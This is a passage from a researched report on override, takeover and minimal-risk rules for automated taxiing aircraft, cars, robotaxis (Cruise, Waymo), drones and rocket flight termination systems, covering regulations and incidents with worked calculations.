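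Boeing (2025) reports tests on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA site in California. Warwick says in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests were part of the joint project with EASA. Engineers in a trailer transcribed the controller's instructions and sent them to the aircraft as data, and the people aboard accepted them before the aircraft moved. This bypassed the automatic listening that EASA's case study describes, and Boeing does not mention an automatic readback. The tests therefore provide evidence about the steering, but little about the one feature that made the level debatable.

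Under the FAA's framework, steering, planning the route and reading back the clearance are separate tasks. All three would apparently count as supervised, since the crew has to monitor each and could do each itself. The FAA considers whether the pilot must monitor the system and can act, not whether the system needs approval first. This makes the readback easy to classify, but it hides the difference between a system that waits for the crew's consent and one that speaks for the crew.

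If the designers gave the system more or less to do, both classifications would change. Only the third version below is close to Boeing's.

| What the taxi system may do | What people can do | EASA level | FAA category for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show nearby obstacles on a map | Pilots steer | 1A | Assistive |
| Suggest a route | Pilots choose a route and steer | 1B | Assistive |
| Steer along a route the crew has approved | Pilots watch and can take over at any time | 2A | Supervised |
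| Exchange steering and radio work with the pilots as the workload changes | Pilots watch and can take over at any time | 2B | Supervised |
| Taxi unwatched and call the pilots if it needs help | Pilots can take over with the normal controls | 3A | Alternative |
| Taxi with nobody aboard | A remote supervisor can order a stop after an alert | 3A | Autonomous |
| Taxi with nobody aboard or supervising | Nobody can intervene | 3B | Autonomous |

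In the first Level 3A version, the pilots can steer the aircraft out of trouble, while in the second, the remote supervisor can only stop it. The FAA would call the steering in the second version autonomous, because stopping the aircraft is not a way of performing that task. A system can therefore be autonomous in the FAA's sense even if a person can shut it down. EASA's level does not distinguish between a person who can only end the operation and one who can do more.

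From Level 2A up, the system controls the same thrust, steering and brakes. The levels differ in whether it may start without approval, how long it may run unmonitored, and who can stop it. A crew's override is less effective at higher speeds. EASA's case study gives 30 knots as the normal maximum for taxiing and 10 knots in turns. Suppose a pilot takes two seconds to notice a missed stop line and brake, and the aircraft then decelerates at 2 m/s². From 10 knots it stops about 17 metres past the line, and from 30 knots about 90 metres past, which at many large airports is enough to reach the middle of the runway. Lowering the speed limit near runways would improve the crew's override more than making the disconnect button more prominent.

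By default, Boeing's system holds short of a runway unless the controller has cleared it to cross, which is a sensible response to this danger. Braking is also a simpler fallback than anything available in flight, and it works almost anywhere on an airfield except on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

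## Automated cars: taking over, handing back and stopping safely

Rules for automated cars have to cover where the car stops, as well as how a person takes over before it has to stop. Unlike a taxiing airliner, which can stop almost anywhere on an airfield, a car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle for traffic arriving at 130 km/h.

For cars with a driver aboard, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods while the driver does something else. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, so its limits apply to both conventional and learned systems. A system may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These restrictions are part of its *operational design domain*, the conditions under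 which it is designed to work.

The original regulation capped speed at 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists four later supplements, none of which changes the limits on overriding or stopping. Another supplement goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), but it concerns approvals for cars that operate in several countries.

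### Steering, braking and accelerating against the system

A driver can override the steering by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough. This threshold prevents accidental overrides, such as when a knee bumps the wheel. It must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, which the system judges from the driver's gaze or head movements. For example, a manufacturer could require more force from a driver who is watching a film.

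The driver overrides the system's speed control by braking harder than the system or by using the brake to hold the car at a standstill. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

Overriding the system does not always switch it off. If the driver brakes while holding the wheel, the system deactivates. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and tells the driver to take over. This way, a startled driver who stamps on the brake does not leave the car with nobody steering. The off switch must resist accidental presses, and the manufacturer must ensure that the driver is holding the wheel when the system switches off, for instance by putting the switch on the wheel.

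When the system turns off, it may not hand over to a more limited function that continuously steers or controls speed, so the driver doesn't have to work out how much of the driving is still automatic. Emergency braking stays available, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering again.

### When the car may suppress the driver's input

The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph allows the system to reduce or suppress any steering, braking or accelerator input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. This would help if, for example, a driver woke suddenly and swerved towards a lorry in the next lane.

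A collision risk counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid the collision. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of v²/(2 × 5) metres, where v is the speed in m/s. This is about 28 metres at 60 km/h and 130 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

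This gives the car a hard limit, but a much narrower one than Airbus's, because it applies only when a collision is imminent. The case for it is also stronger. An airline pilot flying by hand already has a feel for what the aircraft is doing, but a driver who has been watching a film doesn't have that feel for the car, and may well move the wheel wrongly at first. The limit still has the weakness that Qantas 72 exposed. If the sensors register a lorry that isn't there, the car could block a swerve that the driver needs to make. The regulation allows the car to suppress the driver's steering but doesn't require it, so a manufacturer could instead use a soft limit that the driver can override by pulling hard enough on the wheel.

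### Ten seconds, then a stop

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control, and then issue a *transition demand*, an instruction for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does not take over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, or for a failure, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

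The takeover demand starts with a visible signal plus a sound or a vibration. Built-in screens that the driver is using for other things switch off at once. Within four seconds the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile the system keeps driving and may slow the car, but it is not normally allowed to stop it.

If the driver does not respond to the demand to take over, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately only if the system or the car has a severe failure. The manoeuvre ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that an automated road vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue safely.

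The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except for a very short jolt to rouse the driver or after a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and heads for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. A system that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, and the regulation limits it to 60 km/h. If the car needs to change lanes, it normally waits until at least three seconds after the stopping manoeuvre starts, which gives other drivers some notice. After the stop, the system switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

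The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. During a transition demand or a minimum risk manoeuvre, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

The system must also check whether the driver can still respond. If it has not detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. Unbuckling the seat belt, or leaving the seat for more than a second, triggers a demand directly. The table shows what happens when a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h in a car that takes the longest permitted time for each check and then starts to stop as soon as the rules allow.

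| Time since the last sign of an available driver | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The system warns the driver | 1,080 m |
| 45 seconds | The transition demand begins and the screens switch off | 1,630 m |
| 49 seconds | The warning escalates | 1,770 m |
| 55 seconds | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 1,990 m |
| 64 seconds | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² in its own lane | 2,150 m |

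Such a car covers more than two kilometres with nobody fit to drive it. Moving over to the hard shoulder would take longer. The regulation sets ten seconds as a minimum but sets no general maximum, so a manufacturer could let the takeover demand last longer.

### How long drivers need

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator under non-urgent road conditions. The drivers either watched the automation or read a magazine until the car prompted them to take over. The median time to take control was about 4.6 seconds after watching and 6.1 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds.

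Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver but not for the slowest. At 130 km/h, a car that begins to brake after ten seconds takes another nine to stop, so a driver who needs 26 seconds would take the wheel seven seconds after the car had stopped. Stopping is dangerous in a live lane and a nuisance even on a hard shoulder. To wait for that driver, the system would have to drive another 580 metres before braking, but it may have issued the takeover demand because it could not handle that stretch of road.

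In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over and deal with a hazard ahead. Those given five seconds decided sooner, but their responses were generally worse.

Drivers also need time to drive properly after taking the wheel. Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured lane-keeping in a simulator and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Under Regulation 157, the system checks that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors, but a driver can do both long before knowing what is in the next lane. Reducing steering support gradually would help, but the regulation permits this without requiring it.

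All three experiments used simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody and drivers usually expect something to happen. Drivers who have had many uneventful trips might react more slowly.

The results would be more worrying if the car relied on the driver in an emergency. A car at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead will reach the obstacle in five and a half seconds, about half the minimum time for a takeover. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop behind an obstacle by itself at any speed it may operate at. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS depended on pilots responding within seconds, whereas a lane-keeping system has to cope even if the driver never responds. After a severe failure, for example of the sensors or brakes, the system may no longer meet the requirements, and a quick response from the driver could then matter a great deal.

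### Cruise: the car that stopped and then moved again

A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, has no driver to receive a transition demand, so its software must select a minimal risk condition. On 2 October 2023, the software in a San Francisco robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), selected the wrong one. Like its main rival, Waymo, Cruise used machine learning to recognise what the sensors picked up, alongside hand-written software.

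A Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian and put her in the path of the Cruise car, according to Luu's notes on the investigation report that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with her trapped beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

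Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Exponent identified several errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. The location error made the manoeuvre pointless as well as harmful, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her.

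Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor bump, since it clears the road and moves the passengers away from traffic. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car has to stay where it is. The Cruise car could do either, but it chose based on a mistaken assessment of the accident, which made the choice dangerous.

Nobody could have corrected it in time. The car moved at 7.7 mph, or about 3.4 metres per second. Travelling 20 feet takes just under two seconds at a constant 7.7 mph, or about three and a half seconds if the car accelerated smoothly from rest to that speed and then braked smoothly to a stop. A remote worker would have had to notice the movement, understand it and send a command within that time.

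Requiring a person's consent before the car moved would have been more useful. If the car had stayed put until someone had looked through its cameras, that person could probably have seen the woman's legs. Billings also suggested requiring consent for cockpit automation. Regulation 157, which did not apply to the Cruise car, forbids a car to drive off by itself after completing a minimum risk manoeuvre but allows it to do so after an emergency stop.

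Cruise paid the firms that produced the published findings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. This is a reason to be cautious about the findings on who knew what, but less of a reason to doubt the technical account, which is unfavourable to Cruise.

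Cruise's driverless service in California ended largely because of what followed the accident. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits. According to Cruise, the DMV said in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. A regulator told only that the car stopped after the impact would not know to ask why it moved again.

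### Waymo: the cars that waited for an answer

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city had a human check of this kind, and it contributed to a traffic jam. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

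Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but that the car sometimes asks a person to confirm its plan is safe. Waymo reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

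The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software could usually handle a dark signal. Waymo's account of them doesn't include how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so it can't be used to work out how often the software failed.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose five people each need 30 seconds to check a request, and so clear ten a minute together. If 15 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, but a queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. A company can staff a control room for the usual rate of odd situations because they normally happen to different cars at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

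The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a comment on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, some cars may have to move before others, which is difficult to arrange if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

During the power outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Mission Local (2025) reported that the company announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended service, and said on Sunday afternoon that its cars were back on the road. Waymo later began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power outages.

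With that information, a car can treat a dark signal as part of a known outage and ask a person for confirmation less often. That seems right for traffic lights, where a cautious four-way stop is nearly always acceptable. Reducing checks after a collision would be wrong, because the lack of one did far more harm to the woman in San Francisco than a needless check would do by blocking a lane for a few minutes. Hundreds of collisions also rarely happen at once.

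### What remote staff can command

In remote *assistance*, a person advises a car that continues to drive itself, while in remote *driving*, a person elsewhere works the steering and brakes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a company blog post, describes assistance. When a car meets something confusing, it sends a question to a worker, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The software takes the answer into account but stays in control throughout.

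The worker therefore cannot override the car the way a pilot can override an autopilot. If the worker suggests a path and the car's sensors register a cyclist on it, the car can reject the path. This protects people near the car from mistakes by a worker who sees the street only through a video link. It also means the worker may be unable to free a car whose software wrongly registers an obstacle.

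Waymo's staff have broader powers over where the cars go. In December they could suspend the service, order the fleet to park and recall it to the depots. The car determines how to carry out such orders, so they don't require a person to react within a second.

Delay is a good reason not to let remote staff steer cars in traffic. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres for every second that a picture or a command is late. Remote assistance still depends on a connection, so cars that use it, like drones, need a plan for losing it. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or a fire. Waymo's explanation concerns the backlog of requests, so it is unclear how many cars stalled because they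 had no mobile connection. A car that cannot reach anybody has to be able to find a safe place to stop by itself.

### What police and firefighters can do in California

A police officer can wave a human driver away from a fire, but a robotaxi may not recognize the gesture and has nobody aboard for the officer to instruct. California's DMV approved new regulations to address this on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

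Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send them an electronic *geofencing* directive, which marks an area that driverless cars may not enter. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company then has two minutes to direct any of its cars already inside to leave. A company that does not comply risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

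Each company must support first responders' training and keep a plan that explains to them how to deal with its vehicles in an emergency, including how to remove an immobile car from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations* adds that vehicles must have a manual override that first responders can reach, and must let officers at the scene talk to the remote staff.

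The geofence is an exclusion power that works through the company. An official tells the company where its cars may not be, the company instructs the cars, and they drive themselves out. The company has two minutes to send the instruction, so the street may take longer to clear. In a repeat of the December power cut, the cars would have to leave through the same dark intersections, and each might send another request for confirmation on the way. If the mobile network had failed, the instruction might not arrive. The manual override would then be more valuable, because it depends on neither the network nor the car's own driving decisions. But it requires one trained person for every stalled car, when firefighters are also needed for other work.

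The rules also close a gap in traffic law that left officers with no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a rule. Since 1 July, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can investigate and, if the company does not fix the problem, restrict or withdraw its permit. A researcher named Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though tracking violations may be enough to motivate it. A record of notices could matter more than the fines, since every car in the fleet runs the same software and may make the same mistake.

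### The UN regulation for cars that drive themselves

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved much broader rules for *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

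The rules are not yet in force, and the two texts the forum approved take effect in different ways. One is a draft UN regulation, No. 185, which lets countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect through each country's own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country may decline to adopt it after completing its national process, but must give its reason in writing.

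The two texts have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. They divide automated driving into features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, and features that do not. The system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new texts' name for a minimal risk condition. A car without a fallback user must reach that condition with no human help.

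The new rules contain fewer fixed numbers than Regulation 157, which specifies which collisions a car must be able to avoid. For example, if a slower vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 10 metres per second, the car must avoid a collision that is more than about 1.2 seconds away, provided the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe, and on monitoring once the cars are on the road, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Some figures remain in the texts under discussion. A May 2026 proposal to amend the global text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), included a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback, the same figure as in Regulation 157.

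A safety case suits driverless cars better than a short list of tests, because no list would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. But somebody has to check it. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft global text, warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a documentation exercise, in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are safe enough. The draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", also needs objective criteria before anyone can measure a car against it.

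The experts who wrote the rules left part of the fallback question open. In April 2026 they recommended deleting an explanation which implied that cars with and without a fallback user reach a mitigated risk condition differently. The group had not fully explored those differences and postponed the matter to the next phase of work, according to an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The differences are considerable. A car with a driver can stop on the hard shoulder until the driver moves it, while an empty robotaxi stays where it is until its software, its company or a tow truck moves it.

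Draft guidance on the rules also covers instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would let a car with a fallback user respond by handing control to that user. Another appropriate response would be to switch off the automated system so that the car can follow the instruction by some other means. A car with nobody aboard must already have those means, such as remote driving or controls that an officer can use.

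Consumer Reports wants US companies to report, for each incident, whether the system started a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff assisted or drove the car. It also wants them to report how far their cars travel with the system engaged. A regulator could then compare how often different fleets stop in the road and how often they need a person to get them moving again.

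## Uncrewed aircraft and rockets: lost links and flight termination

An uncrewed aircraft's *control link* is the radio connection that carries the remote pilot's commands to the aircraft and sends back its position and condition. A hill, interference or a failed antenna can break the link. A driverless car that loses contact with its company can look for a place to stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying without the pilot's commands until it reaches somewhere it can land. A large rocket that veers off course during launch usually cannot land, so shutting it down means destroying it. In both cases, people choose the response before the flight, and conventional software carries it out.

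### Continue, return, land or terminate

An aircraft that has lost its link has four basic options.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the planned flight | The link will probably come back, or the destination is closer than home | The aircraft flies into weather or traffic that a pilot would have avoided |
| Return to the launch point | The way back is clear and the battery will last | A headwind drains the battery, or a hill stands on the direct line home |
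| Land at once or at a preset site | Power is low, or the ground below is empty | Nobody can check that the site is still clear |
| Terminate the flight, for example by cutting the motors | The aircraft is about to leave its permitted area | It falls on whatever is underneath |

Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer tell the aircraft what to do, so it must already have a plan stored. Air traffic controllers also need to know the plan so they can keep other aircraft out of the way.

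One stored response is rarely right for a whole flight. Suppose a delivery drone flies at 20 metres per second and its battery lasts 25 minutes. In still air it can go 15 kilometres out and get back. If a wind of 8 metres per second is behind it on the way out, it covers the ground at 28 metres per second going and only 12 returning. The furthest distance d from which it can return is then given by

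d/28 + d/12 = 1,500 seconds, so d = 12.6 km.

A drone that lost its link at 14 kilometres and turned back would come down two kilometres short of home. The operator therefore has to use the day's wind to work out where the lost-link instruction should change from "return" to "continue" or "land at the preset site".

The operator also has to decide how long the aircraft should wait before responding to a lost link. Radio links often drop for a second or two, and a drone that turned back each time would seldom complete a delivery. But if it waits a full minute, it flies 1.2 kilometres with nobody able to intervene.

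The FAA has proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, have procedures for when it is lost, and report any loss of control or communication.

### Can a pilot be in command through a stored plan?

UK law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Official guidance still classes a flight as remotely piloted when the drone loses its link and automatically returns home. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper on the law of England and Wales, explains that the guidance treats this return as a preset emergency procedure.

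*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, asks whether a pilot's authority has to be "real time". It suggests that an operator who specifies an action in advance may be exercising authority over it, though "not in a tactical sense".

That works for foreseeable events but is much harder to apply to a pilot in command's power under § 91.3 to break a rule in an emergency. If an air ambulance helicopter is landing on the drone's stored route home, a pilot with a working link could make the drone wait. A stored plan can make it wait only if somebody anticipated the situation and gave the drone a way to detect the helicopter.

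### Why a remote override is not enough

A remote override works only if the command reaches the aircraft. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed dedicated frequencies for drones in early 2023, no US spectrum was licensed exclusively for them. Operators mostly used unlicensed or experimental frequencies, which gave them no right to protection from interference, according to sUAS News' *FCC Starts Rulemaking on Licensed Spectrum for Unmanned Aircraft Use* (2023). The FAA's proposal would bar unlicensed frequencies for control links beyond visual range, and the drone company DroneUp supports the ban. Licensed frequencies should reduce interference, but hills or a broken antenna can still cut the link.

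The link is also more likely to fail when the pilot needs it. Suppose a pilot has to intervene once every 1,000 flight hours, and the link is down 1% of the time. If emergencies and link failures are unrelated, the pilot will be needed but unable to act about once every 100,000 hours. If radio interference causes half of the emergencies and also blocks the link, that will happen about once every 2,000 hours.

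A working link doesn't help if the flight computer has stopped executing commands, so a separate safeguard must not depend on the link or the flight computer. It could be a small unit with its own battery and satellite receiver that cuts the motors when the drone crosses a boundary. The safety trips on the X-62A work on the same principle, except that on the drone no pilot takes over afterwards.

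### Ending a rocket's flight

A *flight termination system* stops a rocket's thrust, usually by breaking open its tanks, so that the wreckage falls in an area cleared of people. For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided whether to use it, watching radar and other tracking data and sending a destruct command by radio if the rocket strayed too far.

The officer had very little time. Take a rocket at a height of 30 kilometres that is climbing at 500 metres per second and moving sideways at 800. If its engines stopped and air resistance were negligible, it would fall for

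t = (500 + √(500² + 2 × 9.81 × 30,000)) / 9.81 ≈ 144 seconds

and land about 115 kilometres away. Now suppose it tips over and accelerates sideways at 20 metres per second squared. Within three seconds the predicted impact point has moved more than eight kilometres. An officer who needs three seconds to decide must therefore work with a boundary at least that far inside the real limit, and may have to destroy rockets that would have recovered.

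An autonomous flight safety system decides on board whether to destroy the rocket. It takes the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, calculates where the rocket would land, and compares the results with rules that engineers loaded before launch. A rule can trigger destruction if the impact point crosses a line, if the rocket fails to pass a certain point on time, or if valid tracking data stop for too long. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017.

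Speed was only one reason for the change. The old method needed tracking radars, command transmitters and trained staff for every launch, which made launches expensive and limited their frequency at each site. It also depended on a radio link, which becomes harder to maintain as the rocket flies away. Onboard systems can also monitor several boosters returning at once.

People still have authority over the system, but they exercise it when they write the rules. A safety officer who suspected a faulty radar could wait for a second source, but the software can do so only if a rule allows it. With nobody aboard, a false alarm destroys only the rocket and its cargo, while a missed failure could kill people on the ground. That imbalance justifies destroying the rocket when the system's data fail, whereas Auto-GCAS does nothing when its data are doubtful.

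For the most hazardous flights, US launch regulations (14 CFR § 450.145) require the flight termination system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by trial alone would take about 3,000 consecutive activations without a failure. Engineers instead test the components and duplicate them. Two independent chains that each work 97% of the time give a combined reliability of 1 − 0.03², or 0.9991.

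### Starship: the command worked and the rocket kept flying

SpaceX launched its first complete Starship rocket from Texas on 20 April 2023 with nobody aboard. SpaceNews reports that three engines were out 15 seconds into the flight and six by 100 seconds. The first stage should have shut down and separated after 2 minutes and 49 seconds, but its engines kept firing and the vehicle began to tumble. Leaking propellant had started fires that cut the connection to the main flight computer, according to Fortune (2023). The vehicle broke apart four minutes after launch.

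SpaceNews reported early on that controllers had triggered the termination. In a later letter quoted by MyRGV, the FAA wrote that the autonomous system had issued the destruct command and that the rocket broke up after "an unexpected delay". Gizmodo reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the delay lasted 40 seconds, so the command came about 3 minutes and 20 seconds into the flight.

According to Aerospace America, the software detected the deviation and issued the destruct command, and SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected. But the explosion did not break the vehicle up promptly. Musk said the charges took too long to rupture the tanks and that the next rocket would need more explosive cord. The full technical findings are not public because the FAA said the law prohibited it from releasing information in the mishap report.

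A second set of detonators would not have helped if the charges were too weak to open the tanks, because duplication only protects against a component that fails to work. Engineers have to test both whether the charges fire and what they do to a tank like the real one under flight conditions.

The 40-second delay matters because the boundaries in the rules are safe only if the rocket breaks up about as fast as the engineers assumed. At 500 metres per second, a rocket travels another 20 kilometres in that time, and further if its engines are still running. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico and nobody was hurt. Near a populated coast, a vehicle could have crossed the boundary the system was meant to enforce during the same delay.

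The FAA (2023) closed the investigation that September with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system. SpaceX said it had improved the system and tested it again for approval. According to the agency's letter, the original licence covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to show it had made the corrections before the FAA would permit another. On the second flight, in November 2023, the system destroyed the upper stage after the stage broke one of the preset rules.

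### One person supervising several aircraft

A remote pilot who supervises 20 drones can intervene in any of them, but not in all of them at once. If each drone needs one minute of attention an hour, the pilot is busy a third of the time, so one alert in three will have to wait. With 40 drones, two in three will. A drone that needs an answer within seconds therefore needs a stored plan for when the pilot is busy, of the same kind it needs for a lost link.

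Bad weather can also affect every drone in the area at once, as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's cars, so the average workload is a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can handle.

The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), recommends keeping the current definition of a remote pilot, which covers a person who monitors an automatic flight and remains "able to intervene and change its course at any time". Some in the industry wanted a new role of "flight supervisor" for people who oversee many aircraft. The Law Commission decided that such a person would still be a remote pilot, even if they intervened only in exceptional cases. It also recommends that remote pilots of commercial flights have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander.

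The Law Commission wants the law to state plainly that one person can be the pilot of several aircraft at once, if the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, approves such flights. It proposes no maximum number, and the Authority would continue to set the number case by case. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, more of those consulted favoured a limit than opposed one, but most of them did not ask for a fixed figure.

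Keeping one responsible person makes it clear who answers for an accident, but it risks holding that person responsible for a drone they had no time to look at. Pritchett raises the same objection to automated cockpits, and the problem grows with the size of the fleet. A case-by-case limit could prevent this if the regulator bases it on the worst few minutes of an operation, when many drones need help at once.

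In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The FAA proposed a general framework, Part 108, in August 2025. The agency must by law issue the final rule by 7 December 2026, but the rule was still under government review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

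The proposal differs from the UK's approach. For larger or riskier operations, a company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would assess case by case any plans to fly several drones at once. For lower-risk operations, companies would have fleet limits, such as 100 drones for package delivery and 25 for farming, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Those limits apply to the company and don't determine how many drones one coordinator may watch.

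Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation rather than fly the drones directly, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025). A coordinator might be able to order a drone to return or land but be unable to steer it around a crane. Flying the drone would then be autonomous as the FAA defines it, because no person could do the task instead. Industry groups objected to losing manual control, and DroneUp opposes replacing the remote pilot with what it considers a vaguely defined role.

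Manual control would add little for small drones in large fleets. A coordinator who takes control of one drone stops watching the others and has to steer using delayed video. DroneUp's concern about training has more merit, because even a person who only chooses between "return" and "land" has to know which is safer in a strong wind.

### Reliable Robotics and Merlin

Two American companies are automating cargo-sized aeroplanes, which share airspace and airports with airliners. In October 2026, Reliable Robotics began demonstration flights of a single-engined Cessna Caravan at the main airport in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The flights are part of a three-year federal programme that will collect data for certification standards and could allow regional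 cargo services before the system is certified.

In Reliable Robotics' design, a pilot on the ground supervises an aircraft that flies itself. The pilot decides where the aircraft should go, for example by sending a new route, and the onboard system works out how to move the controls. A delay of a second or two on the link is tolerable because the pilot does not steer through it. If the link fails, the aircraft can still fly, but it needs a stored plan for where to go.

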